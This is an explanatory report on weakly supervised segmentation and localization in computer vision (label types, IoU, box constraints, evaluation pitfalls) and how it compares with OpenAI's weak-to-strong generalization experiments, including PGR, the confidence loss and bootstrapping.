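# Weakly supervised learning in computer vision and weak-to-strong generalization: how they differ and what they share

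## Labels, masks and the teacher-student setup

Weakly supervised learning trains models on imperfect labels. In ordinary supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, for example a photo labelled with the name of the animal it shows. Collecting these answers takes time and money, and it can be especially expensive in computer vision, where some tasks need the exact outline of every object in the picture. So researchers train on cheaper labels and look for ways to compensate for their flaws. In vision, "weak supervision" usually means a label with less detail than the task needs, such as the word "duck" when the model should learn to trace the duck.

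Weak-to-strong generalization is a newer idea from AI safety research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller models. The labels had the right format, but some were wrong. The large models still became more accurate than the small ones, and the name refers to that effect. The researchers meant the experiment as a stand-in for a problem they expected to face later, when people would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

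The two lines of work share a small vocabulary, and most of it is easiest to learn from pictures.

### The vision tasks

Vision researchers define a task by the output a model must produce. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes three tasks from a yearly object recognition contest that began in 2010: image classification, single-object localization and object detection. *OverFeat* (2013), which presents a system for all three, lists them in order of increasing difficulty, with each a sub-task of the next. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) defines two more tasks, semantic segmentation and instance segmentation, which require pixel-level output. A photo with two ducks can illustrate how these tasks differ.

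| Task | Required output | Two ducks on a lake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | The categories present in the image | "Duck" |
| Single-object localization | The categories, with a bounding box (an upright rectangle) around one instance of each | "Duck" and one box |
| Object detection | A category and a box for every instance | Two boxes, each with the category "duck" |
| Semantic segmentation | A category for every pixel | Every pixel marked duck or water; ducks that touch merge into one region |
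| Instance segmentation | A separate outline for every instance | Two duck outlines, kept apart |

A mask is the set of pixels that a person or a model assigns to an object or a category. Training labels come in the same range of forms as model outputs. Russakovsky and colleagues distinguish image-level labels, which record whether a category is present anywhere in the picture, from object-level labels, which put a box and a category name on one object. Segmentation adds pixel-level labels.

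Whether an image-level label is weak depends on the task. The label "duck" is all a classifier needs, but it is weak for segmentation because the training example lacks the mask the model has to output.

### Ground truth and overlap

To score a model, researchers compare its output with ground truth, the labels they have agreed to treat as correct. These labels are less certain than the term suggests. People make them, often in a hurry and for low pay. For *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images, which took more than 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or about 80 seconds each. One worker drew each outline, and three to five others voted on whether it was good enough. When the team checked how well crowd workers could name the categories in an image, it used a majority vote among seven of the paper's authors as ground truth,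 and those seven often disagreed about whether an object was present.

Now take a photo of one duck on a lake and cut it into 16 patches, four by four. The duck fills 5 of them and water fills the other 11. Real segmentation works on pixels, but patches make the sums short. Here are the ground truth and two other labels for the same photo, with D for duck and a dot for water:

```
ground truth     weak model's mask     tight box
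. . . .          . . . .               . . . .
. D D .          . D D .               . D D D
. D D D          . D D .               . D D D
. . . .          . D D .               . . . .
```

The usual score for a mask is intersection over union, or IoU: the area that two masks share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, write it as

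IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP (true positives) counts the duck patches that the mask catches, FP (false positives) the water patches it wrongly includes, and FN (false negatives) the duck patches it misses. Identical masks score 1 and masks with no overlap score 0.

The weak model's mask covers 4 duck patches and misses 1. It also covers 2 water patches, perhaps because the model mistook the duck's reflection for the duck. So its IoU is 4 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

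The box is the smallest rectangle that holds the whole duck. It covers 6 patches, 5 of duck and 1 of water in the corner. It matches the ground-truth box exactly, so it is a perfect answer to the detection task. It can also serve as a mask if every patch inside it counts as duck, and then it scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The score is this high because the duck is compact, and boxes often do worse as masks. Lin and colleagues show an object with spread limbs that fills less than half of its tight box, so the box would score below one half as a mask.

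The tag, the single word "duck", is correct, but it has no IoU because it doesn't pick out any patches. Someone could use the tag to label the whole photo as duck and get an IoU of 5/16, but that score would measure the labeling rule, not the tag.

Of the three labels, only the weak model's mask has the same format as the ground truth, and it has three wrong patches. The box, read as a mask, has one. The tag is correct but gives no location. Any account of "weak" labels has to allow for both errors and missing detail, and for cases like this one, where the most detailed label has the most errors.

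The share of correct patches is a poor score because a mask with no duck in it would still be right on 11 of 16 patches, or 69%. An early remedy, used in 2007 by PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object that much of the segmentation literature still uses, was to score each category by the share of its true pixels that the model caught, then average over the categories. But that score leaves out false positives, so a mask that covers the whole duck and much of the background still gets full marks for the duck category. Wang and colleagues report that models produced masks that were too large as a result, and that the organizers switched to IoU the next year.

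With several categories, the main measure is the mean IoU (mIoU), which is the average of the IoUs for each category. In the duck photo, the weak model's mask has an IoU of 4/7 for duck and 9/12 for water, so its mIoU is about 0.66. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the same formula for organs and lesions.

The standard mIoU pools the pixels of a category across the entire dataset before dividing, which matters when comparing published numbers. Suppose a second photo shows a duck close up, filling 12 patches, and the model gets all of them right with no extras. The pooled duck IoU over both photos is (4 + 12) / (7 + 12), or 0.84, while the plain average of the two photos' scores is 0.79. Large objects count for more, so a method that does badly on small ones can still score well.

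People can't reach a perfect score either. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of outlines that annotators had drawn independently around the same object. The two outlines of a refrigerator had an IoU of 0.97. Those of a wing, which had less than a hundredth of the area, had an IoU of 0.81, even though the two outlines were about as far apart along the edge in both cases. The same gap takes up a larger share of a small object's area. So an IoU of 0.8 can mean a sloppy mask of a large object, or a mask of a small one as good as a second careful person would draw.

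### Teachers, students and pseudo-labels

In the OpenAI experiments, small models produced the training labels that human annotators usually provide. A model that labels data for another model is a teacher, and the model that trains on those labels is a student. A training label produced by a model or a fixed rule is a pseudo-label, or a pseudo-mask if it is a mask.

*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) defines a pseudo-label more strictly, as a set of class probabilities that a predictive model assigns to an input. It may be soft, such as 0.8 duck and 0.2 water for one patch, or hard, with all the weight on one class. A hard pseudo-label can look exactly like a ground-truth label, and Kage and colleagues distinguish the two only by origin, since a model generated the pseudo-label from the input. A training algorithm receives the same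 numbers either way, so much of this report is about whether the origin matters to the student.

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) first trained a teacher on ImageNet photos with human labels. They took about 300 million more images, ignored any existing labels, and kept those that a small network classified with confidence above 0.3. The teacher then assigned pseudo-labels to these images, and a larger student trained on the human-labeled and pseudo-labeled images together. The teacher labeled clean images, while the student had to reproduce those labels from distorted ones, with parts of its own network switched off at random. They then repeated the process with the student as the new teacher.

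After three rounds, the best student put the right category first for 88.4% of test images, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier network of the same family. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 percentage points of the gain to the larger network and 2.9 to the training method. Vision researchers had thus shown, four years before the OpenAI paper, that a student can outperform its teacher on a standard benchmark.

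The relative size of teacher and student depends on the purpose. In knowledge distillation, a common way to compress a model, the student is often smaller than the teacher so that it runs faster. Xie and colleagues used a student as large as the teacher or larger. Burns and colleagues used students far more capable than their teachers, and they note two other differences from the work of Xie and colleagues, who trained their student from random weights, on ground-truth labels as well as pseudo-labels. Burns and colleagues started with pretrained students and trained them for the task only on the teacher's labels.

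Pretraining is a first round of training on a task with plentiful data. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round that starts from the pretrained weights and trains on the task of interest, where data is scarce. This approach took hold in vision with *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which described a detector trained first on image classification, which had millions of labels, and then on the much smaller set of detection labels. The detector beat the best earlier results on PASCAL VOC 2012 by 30% in relative terms. For language models, pretraining means learning to predict very large amounts of text.

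This makes it harder to tell what a student learned from its labels. If a network can already separate birds from water when fine-tuning begins, a few poor duck masks may be enough to identify which of its existing distinctions the task requires. A network that starts from random weights has to learn that distinction from the training data.

### Zhou's three types

*A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhi-Hua Zhou, 2017) sorts weak supervision into three types.

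- Incomplete supervision: only a subset of the training data has labels. The training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₗ, yₗ), where x is an input and y its label, followed by inputs with no label at all. Someone has outlined the duck in 50 lake photos and left 950 untouched.
- Inexact supervision: the labels are only coarse-grained. In Zhou's formal version a label belongs to a bag of instances and not to any single instance, and a positive label means that at least one instance in the bag is positive, without indicating which. The duck photo is a bag of 16 patches, and the tag "duck" guarantees only that the duck is somewhere among them.
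- Inaccurate supervision: the labels are not always ground truth. The training set looks just like that of ordinary supervised learning, except that some of the y's may be wrong. The weak model's mask belongs here.

Zhou treats the types one at a time but notes that in practice they often occur together. For example, a volunteer who tags a tenth of a collection of lake photos, and occasionally tags a goose as "duck", produces all three types at once.

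A label can also change type depending on how people use it. The tight box around the duck is an inexact label for segmentation, but it becomes an inaccurate one when someone uses it as a mask, because it marks some water as duck. Much of weakly supervised segmentation relies on this kind of conversion. *Literature Review on Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes the mainstream method, which is to train a classifier on image tags, extract a heat map of the regions that drove its decision, and turn the heat map into pseudo-masks. The heat map tends to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, and it sometimes includes things that often appear with the object, such as a chimney in photos tagged "smoke". The segmentation model therefore trains on masks in the full format that contain mistakes, which puts it in nearly the same position as a student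 whose teacher is a weak model.

Zhou's types all describe the labels. He discusses the labeler only as a source of mistakes, which happen when annotators are careless or weary, or when images are hard to categorize. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* (2021), which adopts his scheme, adds annotators who are not experts. Burns and colleagues deliberately set up a situation close to that last case. They call their problem "a special type of weakly supervised learning", meaning training on unreliable labels. Zhang and Zhang use nearly the same phrase for training on tags that may be entirely correct. Zhou's scheme has room for both uses, so it doesn't settle whether a label is weak because of what it leaves out or because of who made it.

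## Labels that say too little: tags, points, scribbles and boxes

If the tag on the lake photo means "at least one patch shows duck", the true mask satisfies it, but so does a mask of the tail alone or one that covers half the lake. A label is weak in form when many different masks satisfy it. Such a label can still be entirely correct.

The 16-patch photo is small enough to count the masks that each kind of label allows.

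| Label | What it settles | Masks that satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tag "duck" | At least one patch is duck | 65,535 |
| One click on the duck | One patch is duck | 32,768 |
| Scribbles | Five patches, some duck and some water | 2,048 |
| Tight 2-by-3 box | The 10 patches outside it are water, and the duck touches all four sides | 32 |
| Full mask | All 16 patches | 1 |

Each of the 16 patches is either duck or water, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible masks. The tag rules out only the mask with no duck. Scribbles that mark five patches leave 11 open, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 masks remain. The box leaves six patches open, which allows 64 masks, but the duck touches all four sides of the box in only 32 of them, as a tight box requires.

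The ranking depends on the photo. If the duck filled the frame, its box would run around the whole picture and allow 51,472 masks, far more than the scribbles do. A photo correctly tagged as having no duck allows only one mask, the empty one, so its tag is as good as a pixel-level label.

Most of the 65,535 masks are scattered patches that no real duck would produce. Training methods rely on this by adding assumptions about what objects look like and using them to choose among the masks that the label allows.

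### What each label costs

*Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (2019) gives annotation times for PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object categories and an average of 2.8 objects per image. Tagging an image takes 20 seconds, one for each category. Drawing boxes takes 38.1 seconds, with 18.5 spent checking categories and 7 on each object if the annotator clicks its outermost points. Full outlines take 239.7 seconds, at 79 seconds per object. In the time it takes to outline the objects in one image, an annotator could draw boxes for about six images or tag twelve.

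When an annotator is already checking which categories an image contains, clicking on one object of each category present takes almost no extra time.

*From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022) describes a way to collect many points without asking anyone to draw. A model proposes a point and a category, and the annotator answers yes or no in about 0.8 seconds. Fifty usable points take about 75 questions, or 60 seconds, and a model trained on 50 points per image reached 96% of the performance of one trained on dense labels. The 60 seconds assume one answer per question, but in the trial with human annotators, two or three people answered every question to reduce errors. Fifty points would then take two to three minutes, not far below the 216 seconds the paper gives for drawing polygons.

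### From label to loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's output fits the label, and training adjusts the model to lower it. With a full mask, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which adds up, over all pixels, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category. A weak label doesn't give the correct category for every pixel, so the loss has to use whatever information the label does give.

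A tag is one fact about the whole image. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe the standard setup in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. The network gives each patch a score for "duck", averages the scores, and compares only the average with the tag. A class activation map (CAM) is the map of those patch scores. Suppose the five duck patches score 3.2 each and the water patches score 0, for an average of 1. One patch with a score of 16 and 15 patches with 0 give the same average, and so does a score of 1 everywhere. The loss is the same in all three cases, but only the first map is useful for finding the duck.

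For points and scribbles, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy over only the marked pixels. If the model gives the correct category a probability of 0.9 on each of the five marked patches, the loss is 5 × −ln 0.9, or about 0.53, whatever it predicts for the other 11. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (Colamonaco, Florea and Maene, 2026) expresses labels as logical statements. A scribble is the statement "this pixel is duck, and this pixel is duck, and so on", and a full mask is the same kind of statement about every pixel. The paper turns such statements into losses by replacing each "and" with a multiplication of probabilities, so scribbles, boxes and general rules about shape can all go into one formula.

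Boxes are harder to use, because pixels outside a box are certainly not part of the object, but the box gives only partial information about the pixels inside. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2020) sets three constraints. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability that pixel i belongs to the object, and |B| the area of the box.

- Emptiness: the sum of pᵢ over all pixels outside the box must be 0.
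- Tightness: the sum of pᵢ along each row and each column of the box must be at least 1, because a line through a tight box should cross the object somewhere.
- Size: the sum of pᵢ over the image must lie between a small fraction of |B| and |B| itself.

A model can satisfy the emptiness constraint by predicting background everywhere, and the tightness constraint by predicting object everywhere, so neither is useful alone. Kervadec and colleagues turn the tightness and size constraints into penalties that rise as a sum nears its limit, so a constraint still has some influence when the model already meets it. Their results on prostate scans and on brain scans with stroke lesions came close to those of full supervision. Applying emptiness as a single constraint on the whole region outside the box also worked much better than applying cross-entropy to the same pixels.

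This form of the tightness constraint requires more than a tight box guarantees. The box around the duck allows 32 masks, but seven of them have an empty middle column, with parts of the duck on either side. The constraint excludes those seven and leaves 25, which is reasonable if the visible object is in one piece but wrong if a mooring post hides the middle of the duck.

How the loss measures "crosses the object" also matters. If it sums probabilities, three patches in a row with probability 0.4 each total 1.2 and meet the constraint, though a cut-off at one half would mark none of them as duck. *Weakly-supervised Instance Segmentation via Class-agnostic Learning with Salient Images* (2021) describes a version that avoids this by using the highest probability in each row or column instead of the sum. The loss pushes that maximum towards 1 for rows and columns that pass through the box and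 towards 0 for those outside it.

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *BoxInst*, get instance masks from boxes with a loss that *PM-VIS* (2024), a paper on video segmentation, reuses and describes as two terms. The projection term pushes the predicted mask's shadows to match the box's. The highest predicted value in each column of the photo gives the mask's shadow on the horizontal axis, and the highest in each row gives its shadow on the vertical axis. For the true duck mask, the shadows are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0, the same as the box's. But all 25 masks in one piece have these shadows, so the projection term can't distinguish between them. The second term helps to do so by rewarding the model for giving neighbouring pixels of similar colour the same label.

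### Where the missing detail comes from

The colour term uses edges in the image to guess where the mask's edges are, since objects usually differ in colour from what is behind them. *Box-supervised Instance Segmentation with Level Set Evolution* (2022) calls this assumption oversimplified. A mallard, for example, has colour edges inside its mask, between its green head, white collar and brown breast, and the breast may be hard to tell from brown reeds right behind it.

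Size and shape are a second source, and the assumptions about them can be very specific. Colamonaco and colleagues tested their method on REFUGE2, a set of eye scans in which the target (the optic disc and the cup inside it) is roughly elliptical. They added a rule that pixels in the corners of the box, outside an ellipse drawn within it, do not belong to the target. The rule uses a fact that any eye doctor could supply but no individual label contains. Without the rule, the mIoU of the masks on the training images fell from 77.9% to 32.5%.

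Such assumptions fail when the labels don't fit them. *Medical image segmentation with imperfect 3D bounding boxes* (2021) gives the example of a doctor drawing one three-dimensional box around an organ. The box has the same width in every slice of the scan, but the organ narrows towards its ends. In the slices near the ends, many lines through the box miss the organ, so the tightness constraint requires object pixels where there are none. The paper found that Kervadec and colleagues' method performed poorly when the boxes were much too wide.

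The third source is masks from another dataset. In *Learning Class-Agnostic Pseudo Mask Generation for Box-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Xie, Ren and colleagues (2021) segmented the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC from boxes. They trained a network to convert a box into a mask for any kind of object, using masks from 60 Microsoft COCO categories that do not overlap with those 20, and then applied it to the VOC boxes. They used no VOC masks in training, but the network still learned from the COCO masks how an object sits in its box.

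Colamonaco and colleagues draw on a much larger store of this kind by starting from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on a billion masks and produces a mask from a point or a box. With box prompts and no further training, SAM's masks for the VOC training images reach an mIoU of 90.5% against the ground truth. Fine-tuning SAM with all the constraints raises this to 94.5%. They removed one constraint at a time to find out where the gain comes from.

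| Constraints used in fine-tuning | mIoU of the masks |
| --- | --- |
| All | 94.5% |
| Without the box constraint | 93.8% |
| Without scribbles | 91.7% |
| Without the rule that category borders follow image edges | 91.0% |
| No fine-tuning, box prompts only | 90.5% |

The rule about edges, which uses no label, mattered most. The box constraint added little, partly because SAM had already received the box as a prompt.

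They then trained a standard segmentation network, Mask2Former, on the resulting masks. It reached 89.1% on the VOC test set, against 86.1% for the same network trained on human masks. Colamonaco and colleagues suspect that flaws in the human masks partly explain why the weakly supervised version did better. SAM's billion masks probably also helped, since the network trained on human VOC masks had no access to them. The result also depends on the network. With the older DeepLabV2, the weakly supervised version scored 78.5% on the test set and the fully supervised one 79.7%. In both cases, "trained from boxes and scribbles" describes only the VOC labels and leaves out most of the mask supervision that went into the model.

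### Localization from tags alone

Points, scribbles and boxes each give the category of at least one patch of an image, while a tag such as "duck" applies only to the image as a whole. Choe and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) that locating an object from tags alone is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine where the object is.

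Their argument replaces each patch with a cue from a finite list, such as duck's head, duck's feet, sky or water. Some cues are foreground and the rest are background. They then assume the learner has a perfect classifier, which outputs for each cue the true probability that a photo containing it has the tag "duck". To get a mask, the learner keeps every patch whose probability reaches some threshold τ.

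The lemma is that a threshold can recover the true mask only if, for every foreground cue F and every background cue B,

p(duck | F) ≥ p(duck | B).

A threshold keeps everything that scores above it, so if water predicts "duck" better than feet do, any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water.

This can happen, for example, with 100 photos tagged "duck" and 100 others (the numbers are invented). The duck photos contain 1,100 patches of water and 40 of webbed feet. The others contain 100 patches of water and 10 of webbed feet, which belong to geese. Then p(duck | feet) = 40/50 = 0.80, and p(duck | water) = 1,100/1,200 ≈ 0.92. A threshold of 0.85 gives a mask that includes the water but not the feet, a threshold of 0.75 gives one that includes both, and no threshold gives the feet alone.

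Choe and colleagues explain such cases by noting that duck photos show much more water than feet, but the ranking also depends on how often each cue appears in photos without a duck. Without the geese, p(duck | feet) would be 1, and the feet would outrank the water even though water patches are 27 times as common in the duck photos.

The goose example also shows that the lemma's assumptions rule out the failure it describes. Choe and colleagues assume that each cue is always foreground or always background, and that the tag is present whenever some patch shows the object. A photo with a duck's foot in it therefore always has the tag, so the probability of the tag given any foreground cue is 1, and no background cue can exceed that. The failure requires cues that ducks share with other things, or tags that miss some of the ducks, and real datasets have both.

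Ties can still cause problems in that setting. If water appeared only in duck photos, p(duck | water) would also be 1, and no threshold could separate the water from the duck. The "≥" in the lemma allows this case. Choe and colleagues exclude ties by assuming that the probabilities vary continuously, which is hard to reconcile with a finite list of cues.

The tie is the stronger argument, and it doesn't depend on thresholds. If every duck photo has a lake in it and no other photo does, the tags fit "duck", "lake" and "duck on a lake" equally well. The survey *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the same ambiguity more generally, noting that a learner can't easily tell whether a category name goes with a distinctive part, the whole object, or the object and its surroundings. Only knowledge from outside the tags can settle that. A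 method can bring in such knowledge through edges, typical shapes or pretrained features, so Choe and colleagues go too far when they write that in such cases "no WSOL method can make a correct prediction" (WSOL is weakly supervised object localization). Their claim does hold for methods that only threshold a classifier's probabilities, and CAM is close to being one.

They propose adding photos that show the confusing background without the object. A photo correctly tagged as having no duck allows only the empty mask, so each of its water patches is a labelled example of "not duck". In the invented collection, 100 photos of empty lakes with 11 water patches each would lower p(duck | water) from 0.92 to 1,100/2,300, or 0.48. The feet would stay at 0.80, so a threshold of 0.6 would separate them from the water.

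The choice of photos matters, though. If the 100 new photos show geese on lakes, with 40 more patches of webbed feet among them, the water still falls to 0.48, but the feet fall to 40/90, or 0.44, so the water is higher again. The photos need the right background and no look-alikes, and finding them takes some knowledge of what the model confuses. Choe and colleagues leave the test to future work, but they conjecture that a shortage of negative photos explains poor results on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Every photo in CUB contains a bird, so the tags can't separate birds from their surroundings.

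### What the methods after CAM gained

If tags alone can't determine where the object is, it is odd that localization from tags seemed to improve every year. Methods after CAM (2016) tried to spread its heat map beyond the most distinctive part of the object, typically by hiding parts of the image or of the network's internal features so that the classifier had to use other parts. By 2019 the reported share of images with both the category and the box correct had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

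These methods need a threshold to turn a heat map into a box, and image tags don't indicate what it should be. Choe and colleagues found that one team picked it by "observing a few qualitative results", others compared settings on the test set, and another ran a grid search. All of these approaches use the true locations, which the methods were supposed to do without.

The evaluation could also overstate progress in localization. Many papers fixed the threshold at 20% of the map's highest value. At that threshold, a flatter map gives a larger box and so a better score, even when the best box obtainable from the map has not improved. The usual metric also required the right category, so better classification could be mistaken for better localization. Two of the later methods, Hide-and-Seek and ACoL, improved classification by an average of 2.8 and 2.3 points, respectively.

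To compare CAM fairly with five later methods, Choe and colleagues ran all six with three network architectures on ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages. They tried 30 random settings for each method and chose among them using a small set of images with known object locations, which was the same for every method. This set had 10 images per category on ImageNet, 5 on CUB and 25 on OpenImages. The metrics did not depend on classification or on a fixed threshold. The table shows CAM's scores and how far each later method scored above or below them, averaged over the architectures.

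| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAM (2016) | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Centred blob, no training | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

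Only 0.2 points remain of three years of gains. Some combinations of method, network and dataset did better. Hide-and-Seek gained 3.5 points on CUB with a ResNet, but lost 4.9 points there with an Inception network.

The few-shot baseline's result is more troubling. The baseline is an ordinary network trained directly on the few images with known locations that the other methods used only for choosing settings, and it beat all of them. One such image per category was enough to overtake CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three were enough on ImageNet. The CUB result somewhat overstates the baseline's strength, because 200 species with one photo each amount to 200 examples of "bird". Still, these labels take little time to make. The ImageNet set needed 18,532 boxes, or about 36 hours of work at 7 seconds a box.

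This protocol still uses a limited amount of ground truth, and its final score uses whichever threshold works best on the test set. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that someone who has only tags could do neither. When they chose the model by its classification accuracy and the threshold from the heat map itself, CAM located 29.4% of the birds in CUB, against 70.4% when true boxes guided both choices. On ImageNet the figures were 46.8% and 64.1%. Part of the problem is that localization peaks early in training and then declines while classification keeps improving, so the best classifier is usually a poor locator.

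To fix this, they automatically generate rough boxes for the validation images and use them to choose both the model and the threshold. CAM located 68.0% of the birds when the boxes came from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and 68.9% when they came from a region proposal network, the part of an object detector that suggests where objects might be.

They also tested newer methods, and the results have changed since 2020. Under the most generous protocol, SAT, from 2023, located 92.1% of the birds in CUB and 70.1% of the objects in ImageNet. With tags alone, it located 70.2% and 66.2%. SAT was far ahead of CAM on CUB and clearly ahead on ImageNet. Its higher scores are roughly level with the few-shot baseline, which scores 94.0% and 68.7% on the same metric. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the method, because SAT ran on a transformer and CAM on an older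 convolutional network.

Automatic boxes can also depend on human labels. Murtaza and colleagues tried a third generator, Selective Search, which merges similar-looking regions without any training. When they used its boxes to set the threshold, CAM's score on CUB dropped to 22.8%. The region proposal network, which did about as well as true boxes, was trained on human-drawn boxes from general datasets such as PASCAL VOC and COCO, both of which include birds.

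## Labels from a less capable labeler

Unlike a tag such as "duck", labels from a less capable labeler leave nothing out, but some of them are wrong. Burns and colleagues call the problem of training a much more capable model on such labels "weak-to-strong learning".

### Three training runs and one ratio

For each task they carried out three steps.

1. Make the weak labeler. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth for one part of the data, then used its predictions on another part as labels. The split matters because a model usually does better on examples it has already trained on, so its labels for those would be unrealistically good.
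2. Train the student. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the small model's labels, with no ground truth for the task.
3. Find the ceiling. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score, the strong ceiling, is an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The student's score usually falls between the teacher's and the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far up it gets:

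PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0, one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and one that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR.

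Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unreliable when the gap is small. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a chance gain of one percentage point in the student's accuracy moves the PGR from 0 to 0.5. Calculating it also requires ground truth, so researchers can do so only for tasks where they could have done without the weak labels.

### Small models in place of people

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments of their answers, which works as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which a person has to label as safe or dangerous. The person can still choose a label, but it may well be wrong.

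A direct test would need a model that outperforms its human supervisors, along with correct labels that those people could not supply. The researchers instead used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a large one in place of the superhuman model, on tasks where ground truth is available for scoring. They can repeat the experiment with any pair of models and any task that has a dataset, without hiring annotators.

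A student may outperform its teacher because of what it learned in pretraining. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to distinguish code that does what the user asked from code that doesn't. The teacher's labels then only have to identify that distinction, which they can do despite many mistakes if they fit it better than any other distinction the model could easily adopt. Improvement isn't guaranteed, however, because training rewards the student for matching the teacher's labels even when they are wrong.

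### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task:

- They turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects from ethics to commonsense reasoning, into yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score 50%.
- For chess puzzles, the model had to name the best first move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student.
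- For reward modeling, the model had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. OpenAI used this data to train reward models for ChatGPT, which score a chatbot's answers during its training.

Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, with no special method, gave these results.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | Method that helped most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
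| Language datasets | Above 20% across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Extra pretraining on the task's text |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing. The paper gives different figures for the size of the gain on language tasks. Its introduction reports a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about half for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The detailed results give a median PGR of about 25% for the largest student with the smallest teacher.

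The chess results are worse than PGR suggests. The pretraining data included chess games, so the large models could solve some puzzles before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker teachers, some students solved fewer puzzles than they had before. PGR doesn't show this because it compares the student with its teacher, not with its own earlier performance.

Reward modeling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, had the lowest performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without better methods.

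### The confidence loss

If the student's own judgment is often better than the teacher's, it may help to train the student partly on its own answers. The auxiliary confidence loss does this by adding a second term to the usual cross-entropy (CE):

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on input x, and f_w(x) is the teacher's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's answer rounded to yes or no at threshold t. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

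The same loss can be written as ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.4 and the student 0.9. In plain fine-tuning the target is 0.4, so training pushes the student towards the wrong answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, and the student keeps its correct answer. The student keeps confident wrong answers in the same way, so the method helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

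A student could also satisfy the second term by answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the answers count as yes. This method requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and they consider it practical only when there are few classes.

On language tasks, the loss raised the median PGR for the smallest teacher and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It did not help, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size and on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on ground-truth labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later compared several methods on open models, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

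### Bootstrapping and extra pretraining

In chess, the PGR was high when the labeler and student were close in size but fell to low values as the gap grew, which suggests crossing a large gap in several small steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for the next size up, and so on to the largest. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. The final student did clearly better than one trained directly on the smallest model's labels, especially when the student was large.

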